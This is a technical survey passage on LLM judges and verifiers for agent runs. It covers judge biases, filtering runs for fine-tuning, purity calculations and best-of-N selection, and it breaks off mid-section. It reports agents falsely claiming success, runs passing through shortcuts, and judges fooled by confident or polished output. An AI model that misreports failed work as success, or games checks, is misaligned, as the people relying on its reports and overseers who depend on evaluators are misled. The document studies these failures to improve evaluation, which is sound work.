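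Similar responses are a harder case than identical ones. A judge with no average preference for either position may still change its verdict when two similar responses swap places. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and declare a tie if the verdicts differ. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, this produced ties on 32.8 per cent of pairs when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, still in both orders, cut the ties to 12.5 per cent.

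Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better response with a superficially appealing one, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Every LLMBar pair has a correct answer, so each tie counts as an error. A developer building training data can instead drop the tied pairs, which loses some data but avoids training on verdicts that depend on the order. With many candidates, comparing each one with the next, and the last with the first, puts every candidate in both positions without doubling the number of calls.

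### Length

Soumik tested for length bias by padding responses without adding information and checking whether judges preferred the padded versions. The test used 50 pairs, in which the longer response was about 2.8 times the length of the other. The bias towards the longer response was 0.44 for Llama, 0.40 for Gemini Pro, 0.24 for Gemini Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude. With 50 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error can be as wide as 0.28 either way, so only Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly biased.

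A second test checks whether the judge still prefers complete answers. Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40 per cent of their length, and the five judges preferred the full version 88 to 100 per cent of the time. A blanket penalty on length would therefore also lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are more complete. None of the prompting methods Soumik tried reduced length bias across all the judges.

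The problem extends to judges that also handle images. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), these judges were more vulnerable to padding than to changes of order. For agents, extra actions may have the same effect as extra words. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, suggests that judges given only a list of an agent's requests to apps treat longer lists as evidence of success. That test compared failed runs only with each other, so it doesn't show how much the effect would distort a choice between good and bad runs. Developers can check whether their own judge's scores rise with length among runs that all passed or all failed the tests.

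### The judge's own output

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote, and sometimes text from related models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal.

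Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured bias as how often a model picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline of how often it picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked itself in 74.1 per cent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a bias of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers, with a bias of −0.23. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. These figures depend on the two scoring models being fair, and human experts agreed with those models' labels of whether two answers were equal on 79.8 per cent of deliberately hard pairs.

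The evidence of self-preference is weaker for agent runs. On AgentRewardBench, Li found that all 15 evaluators accepted Claude's failed runs more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. The gap for a Claude 3.7 judge was 5.7 points, close to that average, so it is weak evidence of self-preference. A test for self-preference should therefore change the judge's model family and check whether the preference changes with it.

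One remedy is to judge answers on separate criteria. Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average among the strongly biased models. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat with a self-preference of about 0.21. The original method scored each answer alone, so some of the improvement may come from comparing answers directly.

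Criteria alone helped less in Soumik's tests. Having judges score five criteria before giving a verdict changed their agreement with people on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points.

### Polish

Style bias was the largest bias Soumik measured. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown. The bias towards markdown was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Gemini Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting can make text easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The gap is large, though two people are too few for a precise benchmark.

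Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends giving all responses the same formatting before judging, which removes formatting as a cue.

A run can also look polished because the work itself is plausible. The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested missed more errors by stronger models. Similarly, Li's judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger coding agents, even among failures on the same issue. The gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the 35 agents was 21 to 26 points. Reformatting cannot fix this, because the code itself probably misleads the judge.

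Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a model repeatedly revise a judge's rubric to match the known outcomes of a set of runs. On held-out customer-service runs, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent. That is a difference of only three runs, so the result is only suggestive.

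### Claims of success

Advani calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have completed the task but the environment shows that it failed. In tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, a program checks the final state of the environment. About 36 per cent of the 1,730 failed runs that Advani examined were false successes.

On a scale from 0 to 1, three LLM judges scored runs containing phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that admitted failure. Some of this gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But the judges could hardly tell false claims of success from true ones, with no AUC above 0.65 across five judges and several prompts. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks, so the text contained clues. However, the classifier did not transfer well between airline and retail tasks, and the judges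 were models from 2024 and 2025.

A developer can test whether confident wording sways a judge by taking failed runs, rewriting only the final message as a confident claim of success, and scoring both versions. The actions and the outcome stay the same, so any systematic rise in score comes from the wording. In a preliminary test of this kind, Advani found that the rewrite changed roughly 20 to 25 per cent of verdicts.

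Li's newer judges were not measurably swayed by such claims when they could see the code. For 2,100 combinations of agent and issue, Li randomly varied whether the judge saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, or the patch with that agent's message from another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the three judges' acceptance rates for failed patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. The upper limits of the 95 per cent intervals were no higher than +3.5 points.

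The two results may differ because of what the judge could see. A patch contains the work itself, while a customer-service transcript may not show whether a refund went through. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) supports this explanation. A judge accepted 40 per cent of regressions (changes that made the result worse) on one task, but none on a task where the transcript showed the true result. Agents checking their own work still failed on that second task.

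### Reference answers and tools

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare a run with. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained evaluators to work with or without a reference, but chose not to let them write their own. Solving a task is usually harder than checking a solution, so an evaluator's own reference may be wrong, and a wrong reference can severely reduce accuracy. Even correct information may help only a little. When Advani gave judges the full task specification, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.53, while Llama's did not improve. A judge may also reject a valid solution because it differs from the reference, much as some of the agent-written verifiers in VerifierBench did.

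Tools let a judge check facts. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIR-Judge, which can write and run Python code before giving a verdict. In one example, the task was to write a poem of at least 350 words. A text-only judge gave the length as 392 words and passed the poem. TIR-Judge counted the words with code, found 321 and failed it.

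They trained TIR-Judge by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples with known preferences. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct verdict, valid format and proper tool use} \\ 0.1 & \text{correct verdict, but a fault in format or tool use} \\ 0 & \text{wrong verdict.} \end{cases}$$

The judge used tools properly if its code was error-free and it made at most three calls. On safety and general helpfulness questions, it earned the full reward only if it used no tools, which discouraged unnecessary calls.

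Training mattered more than access to the code tool. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark where judges pick the correct response, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model was 65.5 per cent accurate without code and 65.7 per cent accurate with it. When it rated one response at a time, adding code lowered its accuracy from 61.1 to 56.7 per cent. The version of TIR-Judge trained without a teacher model reached 75.7 per cent when comparing pairs.

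In a controlled comparison, judges trained without the code tool did slightly better on chat and safety questions. Counting words with code prevents one kind of mistake, but code can't determine whether an explanation is clear, so the judge could still prefer polished writing. TIR-Judge's code also works only on text and doesn't inspect an agent's environment. For agents, the closest equivalent is an evaluator that searches the repository, as Dockerless does for coding tasks, or checks the final database.

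### Panels from several model families

A panel averages the scores or votes of different judges. If judge $k$ has bias $B_{\text{shared}} + d_k$, the bias of a panel of $K$ judges is

$$\bar B = B_{\text{shared}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k.$$

The individual parts $d_k$ may cancel, but the shared part remains no matter how many judges there are. Using models from several companies makes cancellation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

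Li found one case where a panel of four judges worked well. On retail tasks from tau-bench, an earlier version of tau2-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in every conversation. The automatic reward did not check for this, but GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when rejecting Claude's successful runs. A developer who cares about the policy might agree with GPT-6 Sol. The other three judges overestimated Claude's lead. Accepting a run only if at least three of the four judges accepted it brought the estimated gap between the agents to within 0.5 points of the true gap.

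On SWE-bench Verified, the judges tended to make mistakes in the same direction. Li compared pairs of successive agent versions and measured how far the judged difference in success was from the difference in test results. The average error was 3.8 points for single judges and 4.3 points for a majority vote of three. Averaging the three judges' stated probabilities lowered the error to 3.0 points, but three judges cost about three times as much as one.

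### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers sometimes check a judge by comparing it with another judge. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) does this for a pipeline that trains agents to give each subagent (an agent that handles part of a task) only the tools and files it needs. GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 runs and judged them itself, and 2,871 passed. GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol agreed on 91 per cent of the overall verdicts for 100 randomly chosen unfiltered runs, in a comparison that used no human labels.

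With pass/fail verdicts, exactly one judge is right on each of the 9 runs where they disagree. On the other 91, both are right or both are wrong. If both are right on $x$ of those runs, the average accuracy of the two judges is

$$\frac{9 + 2x}{200}.$$

If two judges give the same pass/fail verdict on 91 of 100 runs, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 4.5 per cent, if both are wrong on all 91, to 95.5 per cent, if both are right on all 91. The low end is implausible, but the judges could plausibly share a moderate number of errors. If both were fooled by the same 20 polished failures and were right on the other 71 runs where they agreed, their average accuracy would be 75.5 per cent, even though they would still agree on 91 per cent of runs.

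The agreement shows that replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would change few filtering decisions, and the paper presents the comparison as a test of this. It can't show that GPT-6 Sol's decisions are correct, and on Li's code patches GPT-6 Sol accepted 40 per cent of the median agent's failures. Better evidence that the filter works is that models trained on randomly selected runs performed worse, although this doesn't show how many bad runs the filter accepted.

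To find errors that the judges share, people need to label some of the runs on which the judges agree. For a filter, the most useful runs to label are those that both judges accepted, because a second judge cannot expose the errors in them. If people check 30 of these runs at random and find no failures, the true failure rate among all the runs that both judges accepted could still be as high as about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

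## Filtering out failed runs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), also called filtered behaviour cloning, trains a model only on the runs that passed the evaluator. According to *FailForge* (2026), most training pipelines for coding agents keep the verified runs and discard the rest. Some failed runs get past the evaluator, and these make up a larger share of the training data when the tasks are harder.

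### The procedure

RFT has five steps:

1. Sampling. A model attempts every training task, usually several times.
2. Scoring. An evaluator gives each run $\tau$ a score $s(\tau)$.
3. Thresholding. The developer keeps the runs with $s(\tau) \ge c$. With a test suite, this usually means the runs that pass every test.
4. Deduplication. The developer removes copies and near-copies, and may limit the number of runs per task so that easy tasks don't dominate.
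5. Training. The model learns to reproduce the remaining runs with the ordinary supervised loss.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, followed this recipe with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They cut 21,336 software tasks to 7,249, partly by dropping tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 repetitions. The model attempted each remaining task ten times, and 6,548 of the roughly 72,500 runs (9 per cent) passed the tests. The researchers then trained the model once on the passing runs, leaving turns with formatting errors out of the loss. Its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.4 to 20.5 per cent.

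Much of this gain probably came from better formatting, since the model's main fault had been badly formatted commands. Runs full of such commands seldom pass, so the filter removes most of them even though the tests don't check formatting. The two figures compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

The runs can also come from a stronger teacher. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt synthetic coding tasks in three harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands). They kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. They point out that a passing run also shows that a synthetic task is solvable, which is true only if false positives are rare. With an FPR of 0.1, an impossible task has a 65 per cent chance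 of getting at least one of ten runs accepted.

Training on extra runs of the same task seems to help little. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used recordings of agents' runs to rebuild the files and programs the agents had worked with, then set new tasks in these environments. They doubled a training set of 17,600 runs in several ways and tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Adding a second solution to each task raised the score from 53.2 to 53.9, while adding new tasks in new environments raised it to 56.0. Scores varied by 2 to 4 points between evaluation runs, so this is weak evidence for limiting the number of runs per task.

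### How clean the accepted runs are

The purity of the accepted set is the share of its runs that are truly good. Suppose a share $p$ of $N$ runs is good. The evaluator accepts $Np\,\mathrm{TPR}$ good runs and $N(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$ bad ones, so

$$\text{purity} = \frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The following table applies this to an evaluator with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, for 1,000 runs at each difficulty level.

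| Share of runs that are good | Good runs accepted | Bad runs accepted | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

In the last row, most of the runs that passed the filter are bad, although the evaluator is the same. Failures there are 19 times as common as successes, and one in ten gets through. Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the effect of the evaluator clearer:

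$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This evaluator multiplies the odds that a run is good by 8, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 3 to 7 become 24 to 7, while odds of 1 to 19 become only 8 to 19.

For hard tasks, reducing false positives therefore improves purity much more than keeping more of the successful runs. At a 5 per cent success rate, raising the TPR from 80 to 100 per cent increases purity only from 30 to 34 per cent, while halving the FPR increases it to 46 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent purity would require an FPR below 0.5 per cent.

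Few of the evaluators measured so far come close to that. At the average error rates of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers in VerifierBench, purity would be about 40 per cent when 5 per cent of runs succeed. The bad solutions in that benchmark included deliberate attacks, so ordinary failures may be easier to catch. However, the table may be optimistic because it assumes constant error rates, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept fewer correct answers on harder problems.

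The threshold also matters. In the earlier example of four runs, with a threshold of 0.5, evaluator 1 keeps the good runs A and B, so purity is 100 per cent. Evaluator 2 keeps A and the bad runs C and D, so purity drops from 50 per cent before filtering to 33 per cent after it. Raising evaluator 2's threshold to 0.85 would leave only A, making the accepted set pure but removing half the good runs. No threshold would let evaluator 2 keep B without also keeping C and D.

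### What filtering gained

Wu and colleagues tested whether the benefit of filtering out failed runs justifies discarding their data. They had Qwen3.7-Max attempt the new tasks and used tests written by an LLM agent to identify the passing runs. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on either all the runs or only the passing ones.

On tasks within a single project, the teacher passed 72.3 per cent of the time. Filtering cut the data from 35,100 runs to 25,400 and barely changed the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, which rose from 56.0 to 56.4. On harder tasks spanning two projects, the teacher passed 49.2 per cent of the time. Filtering cut the data from 7,100 runs to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. The untrained model scored 46.2.

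Filtering should help more in the second case, where it had more failures to remove. However, each score averages six evaluation runs, and if the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 2.2-point gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. The safer conclusion is that removing the failed runs did no harm and saved training time.

Filtering had a larger effect on web agents. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 203,238 runs, each on a different website, with no human supervision. A rule dropped runs that did not end with a proper "finish" action. An LLM judge then looked at the task and the last three screenshots and rejected runs that had not completed the task. Only about 30 per cent of the steps survived both filters. Another model rewrote the reasoning in the surviving steps into a uniform style. Tang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model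 on data from different versions of this pipeline and tested each trained version on 300 tasks on live websites.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% |
| Raw runs | 24.0% |
| Rule only | 27.0% |
| Judge only | 29.0% |
| Rule and judge | 31.0% |
| Rule and judge, with rewritten reasoning | 33.3% |

The full pipeline beat the raw data by 9.3 points. Rewriting accounted for 2.3 points and the filters for the other 7.0. With 300 tasks, most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The model trained on the raw runs solved five fewer tasks than its untrained version, a difference too small to show that the training harmed it. A different LLM judge scored the final test, so part of the gain could reflect behaviour that LLM judges tend to score highly.

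*daVinci-Agency* (2026) compared fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on filtered and unfiltered data, with 1,181 samples in each set. The unfiltered set lowered the model's average score over five benchmarks from 0.405 to 0.205, while the filtered set raised it only slightly, to 0.421. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

### Combining two kinds of check

A filter can select runs by their result, the agent's behaviour, or both. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, compared these options for agents that train small language models. Their behaviour filter removed runs in which the agent showed known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at failed cases. Their outcome filter removed runs whose final model was not measurably better at the target task.

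They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the runs that passed the filters and tested it on 12 model-training tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting model, and 100 means matching the official instruction-tuned version. The behaviour filter alone, which ignored whether the final model had improved, gave 30.66, slightly better than the outcome filter alone at 26.13. Using both filters gave 53.29, compared with 5.80 for the agent before this training. More than half of the gain from adding the outcome filter to the behaviour filter came from one of the four target benchmarks, a test of function calling, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

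*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, which generates office-style tasks that can be scored in two ways. Programs check exact values and the state of files, and an LLM judge rates the quality of the content. The researchers built three training sets of 1,000 runs each from the same candidate tasks, using a threshold of 0.7 on the judge's score, the programmatic score or the average of the two. The model trained on runs filtered by the average scored highest on both benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, it scored 22.11, compared with 15.62 for the judge's score alone and 14.89 for the programmatic score alone. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional work, it scored 15.39, compared with 11.18 for the judge's score and 10.92 for the programmatic score.

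Averaging the two scores may explain part of this result. Neither score can exceed 1, so a run that averages 0.7 must score at least 0.4 on both. A well-written report with mostly wrong figures could pass the judge's filter, and a table with the right figures and a useless explanation could pass the programmatic one, but the combined filter would reject both. The two checks probably also make different mistakes, while two LLM judges often make the same ones.

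### When unfiltered data did better

Some experiments with command-line agents found the opposite. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on all 264,207 of DeepSeek-V3.2's runs at synthetic tasks, but only 5.06 per cent after training on just the 83,448 successful runs. The smaller set had less than a third of the data, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

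*Terminal-World* (2026) separates the two effects with the same teacher and another 8-billion-parameter student. The student scored 15.7 per cent after training on all 5,700 runs, compared with 10.1 per cent after training on only the 2,300 successful runs and 12.4 per cent after training on a mix of 2,300 successful and failed runs. The paper attributes the mixed set's advantage to failed runs covering harder tasks and showing more recovery from errors. However, the gap between the two sets of equal size is only two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, both for this student and for a 14-billion-parameter one.

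The tests in both studies may also have rejected good runs. The first pipeline generated no reference solutions, so it could not try its tests on a known correct answer. Terminal-World's checks catch tests that pass before the agent has done anything, but not tests that reject correct work. VerifierBench shows how common such wrong rejections can be. If many of the "failures" were successes, keeping them would help.

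The strength of the teacher probably matters too. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 38.2 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the students solved about 2 per cent before training, so they could learn a lot even from its failed runs. In *daVinci-Agency*, by contrast, GLM-4.6 trained on its own runs and could learn little from its failures. This explanation is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways.

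*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a student model can learn from failures alone. A 32-billion-parameter coding model was fine-tuned on 5,000 teacher runs that passed the tests, 5,000 that failed, or all 10,000. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 7.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Training on the passing runs raised this to 30.9 per cent, and training on the failed runs raised it to 28.5 per cent, a gain about nine-tenths as large. Training on all 10,000 also gave 28.5 per cent. Filtering out the failed runs therefore added 2.4 percentage points, but most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher, whether or not its runs passed.

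Strict filtering also brought no clear gain for *SERA* (2026), which trains coding agents without tests. A teacher model changes some code and describes the change, then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. Each run's score is the share of changed lines in the first patch that also appear in the second. Runs that scored 0 were at least as useful for training as runs with higher scores. One likely reason is that the score is a poor measure of correctness, because two valid fixes can share few lines.

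### What filtering loses

Filtering is most likely to remove hard tasks from the training data. If 5 per cent of runs at a task succeed and the evaluator's TPR is 0.8, ten attempts have only a 34 per cent chance of producing at least one successful run that the filter accepts. At 30 per cent success, the chance is 94 per cent. Gao and colleagues saw this effect with difficult maths problems, which made up many of their training tasks. Runs at these problems rarely led to a measurable improvement, so the filter removed most of those runs. Their agent then scored 0 on the AIME 2025 part of the test, a set of competition maths problems.

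More attempts at hard tasks can return some of those tasks to the filtered data, but they don't increase the share of good runs among those accepted. With an FPR of 0.1, ten attempts at a task with 5 per cent success yield on average 0.4 good accepted runs and 0.95 bad ones. A developer who rebalances the data towards hard tasks this way will lower the overall share of good runs unless the evaluator also improves.

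Filtering also discards useful steps in failed runs. Slinko and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label every step, and it marked only 7.1 per cent of the steps in failed runs as harmful. The true share is probably higher, because the model found only 28 per cent of the harmful steps that people had marked in a small sample. Even so, the people's labels suggested that at most 24 per cent of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. An alternative to discarding the whole run is to mask the harmful steps and train on the rest, which is a form of weighting. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that keeping only successful runs can remove examples, such as failed installations and version conflicts, that an agent needs to learn diagnosis and recovery.

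A filter can keep examples of agents recovering from failure by judging each round of a session separately. For conversations with several requests, Wu and colleagues removed any failed rounds at the end but left earlier failures in, and they kept the session if at least two rounds had passed. As a result, 69.6 per cent of the 3,079 sessions they kept contain a failure that the agent later repaired.

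Successful runs also contain bad steps, and RFT trains on those steps as if they were good. Claude marked 4.1 per cent of the steps in Slinko and colleagues' successful runs as harmful, more than half the rate for failed runs. Some runs also succeed by taking shortcuts. In *Meta-Task* (2026), an LLM judge reviewed 5,004 runs that had passed their tests and kept 3,221. Many of the rejected runs were very short or involved tasks whose files revealed too much of the answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set scored 3.3 points higher on pass@1 than one trained on the full set.

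A pass/fail filter discards near misses along with total failures. Zhang and colleagues join five coding tasks into one long task, and a run passes only if it solves all five. If an agent solves each task 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 33 per cent of its runs pass. Another 41 per cent solve exactly four tasks, and the filter discards them.

Extra filtering criteria can remove skills the developer wanted to keep. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a voice assistant on runs that gave the right answer without talking too much. The limit on speech applied to every task, and the assistant got worse at questions that need several lookups in a row. The timing of its tool calls, which no criterion covered, drifted from round to round.

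### When filtering is enough

Filtering is often enough when the model or its teacher already succeeds fairly often and the evaluator rarely accepts failures. According to the purity formula, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, a purity of 90 per cent needs a success rate of at least 53 per cent. With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.01, a success rate of about 10 per cent is enough. Calculating this separately for easy and hard tasks is better, because an average can hide a group of hard tasks where most accepted runs are bad.

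Filtering also works well for faults that good examples can fix, such as malformed commands, and it can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Golubev and colleagues prepared their model this way, and reinforcement learning then raised its pass@1 from 20.5 to 39.0 per cent. When successes are rare, or most failures are near misses, filtering leaves too little to learn from, so the developer needs better runs or a way to use parts of the failed ones.

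Developers can test a filter by training a separate model on each of three sets: all the runs, the accepted runs, and a random sample of the same size as the accepted set. If the model trained on the accepted runs beats the one trained on the random sample but not the one trained on all the runs, the filter selects better runs than chance but discards too many. If it doesn't beat the one trained on the random sample, the filter isn't improving the data, and the developer should check the rejected runs for false negatives before making the filter stricter.

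## Choosing the best of several candidate runs

When too few runs pass a filter, the developer can instead keep the highest-scoring of N runs for each task, a method called best-of-N. This doesn't change the model's weights, so any improvement comes from using the evaluator's scores to select runs.

When the agent is in use, it gives the user the chosen run as its answer. Generating N candidate runs takes N times as much compute as generating one, and each run needs its own copy of the environment. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that an agent working on a user's own computer has no spare copies to try things on. The choice is also made only after the runs have finished, so it can't correct a run that is going wrong.

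Neither problem matters much in a training pipeline, which already runs agents in sandboxes. The developer fine-tunes the model on the winning runs. Best-of-N keeps exactly one run per task, so easy tasks can't crowd out hard ones as they can with a threshold filter. But it also keeps a run when every attempt failed. If 5 per cent of runs at a task succeed, eight attempts will all fail 66 per cent of the time, and one of them will still go into the training data. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum score from the winner as well.

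### What an imperfect evaluator can reach

Suppose that 30 per cent of runs succeed at every task and the agent makes eight runs. A perfect chooser succeeds whenever at least one run is good, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N = 1 - 0.7^8 = 0.94.$$

Any method of choosing among candidate runs can succeed only on tasks where at least one candidate is correct, so the share of such tasks is an upper limit on its accuracy. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that letting a model zoom in on video frames and retrieve more of them did not raise this limit, because the extra evidence led to no new correct answers.

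Now take the evaluator from the filtering example, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. It picks at random among the runs it accepts, or among all the runs if it accepts none. It accepts any one run with probability $a = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$. Of the accepted runs, $0.24/0.31$ or 77 per cent are good, and of the rejected ones $0.06/0.69$ or 9 per cent are. The chance of ending up with a good run is therefore

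$$0.77\,\bigl(1 - 0.69^N\bigr) + 0.09 \times 0.69^N.$$

| Runs per task | Perfect chooser | This evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 62% |
| 8 | 94% | 74% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 77% |
| 32 | about 100% | 77% |

The limit of 77 per cent equals the purity of the filtered set, because picking a random accepted run is the same as drawing one from that set. More candidates make it more likely that the evaluator accepts something, but they don't make the accepted runs better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives almost the same formula and shows that false positives do little harm when N is small but set the limit when N is large. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05 would raise the result with eight runs to 81 per cent, which is above the limit for extra runs alone.

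These figures apply when all tasks are equally hard. If half the tasks have a success rate of 5 per cent and the other half 55 per cent, the average is still 30 per cent, but with eight runs the perfect chooser succeeds on only 67 per cent of tasks and this evaluator on 56 per cent.

The evaluator matters only when the candidates differ in quality. For two candidates, *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives a formula that implies a gain over random choice of

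$$\frac{q}{2}\,(2A - 1),$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs with one good and one bad run, and $A$ is how often the chooser picks the good one. For a pass/fail evaluator that breaks ties at random, $2A - 1$ equals Youden's index. In the example, 42 per cent of pairs are mixed and the index is 0.7, so the gain is 14.7 points, which matches the second row of the table.

### Scoring runs alone or against each other

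In pointwise scoring, the evaluator scores each run by itself, which takes $N$ judgments for $N$ runs. In pairwise scoring, it compares two runs at a time. Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ judgments, or 28 for eight runs and 190 for 20. Bhandari and colleagues use a third format, listwise choice, in which a model sees all the candidates at once and picks the best. They use it to choose each action while the agent works, so the choice can still affect the rest of the run.

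Side-by-side comparison probably helps a judge notice small differences, but it also introduces position bias. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pointwise and pairwise judging on software issues from SWE-bench Lite, where a single attempt succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time. Pointwise choice raised this to 29.7 per cent, and an existing pairwise method raised it to 31.0 per cent. The gap was much larger on competition maths problems from HMMT, where pointwise choice reached 63.5 per cent and pairwise choice 73.3 per cent. But the pairwise method made about three times as many judgments, so some of its advantage may come from the extra judging.

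Pointwise scores also tie often. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had models rate 32 runs per task from 0 to 1 and broke ties at random. On one task, only one of the 32 runs was good. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes and picked the good run 3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The much larger GLM-5.2 picked it every time.

When several runs pass a test suite, they tie, and a second evaluator can rank them. Picking one of the tied runs at random at least adds no new bias. A fixed rule could add one. For example, always keeping the longest run would select for length.

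Suvarna and colleagues measured how much of the available gain each model captured:

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\text{success of chosen runs} - \text{pass@1}}{\text{pass@}N - \text{pass@1}},$$

where pass@N is the share of tasks with at least one good run among N. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, random choice succeeded 42 per cent of the time and a perfect chooser would have reached 85 per cent. Two 9-billion-parameter models captured 28 and 31 per cent of that gap, and GLM-5.2 captured 53 per cent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the small models captured 41 and 45 per cent and GLM-5.2 captured 65 per cent.

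Training can make a small model much better at choosing runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on runs with annotated failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 90.2 per cent of the runs Scout chose succeeded, compared with 84.3 per cent of those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same candidates.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

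LLM-as-a-Verifier, Kwok and colleagues' method, gets more information out of an ordinary LLM judge without training it. The judge sees the task, one criterion and two runs, and scores each run on a 20-level scale. The run's score is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, whereas a standard judge would report only the most likely level. Suppose the scale has five levels, and the judge gives run A a 45 per cent chance of a 4 and a 55 per cent chance of a 5, and run B a 30 per cent chance of a 4 and a 70 per cent chance of a 5. A standard judge would give both runs a 5, but the weighted averages are 4.55 for A and 4.70 for B, so B wins.

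The method then averages over repeated judgments and separate criteria:

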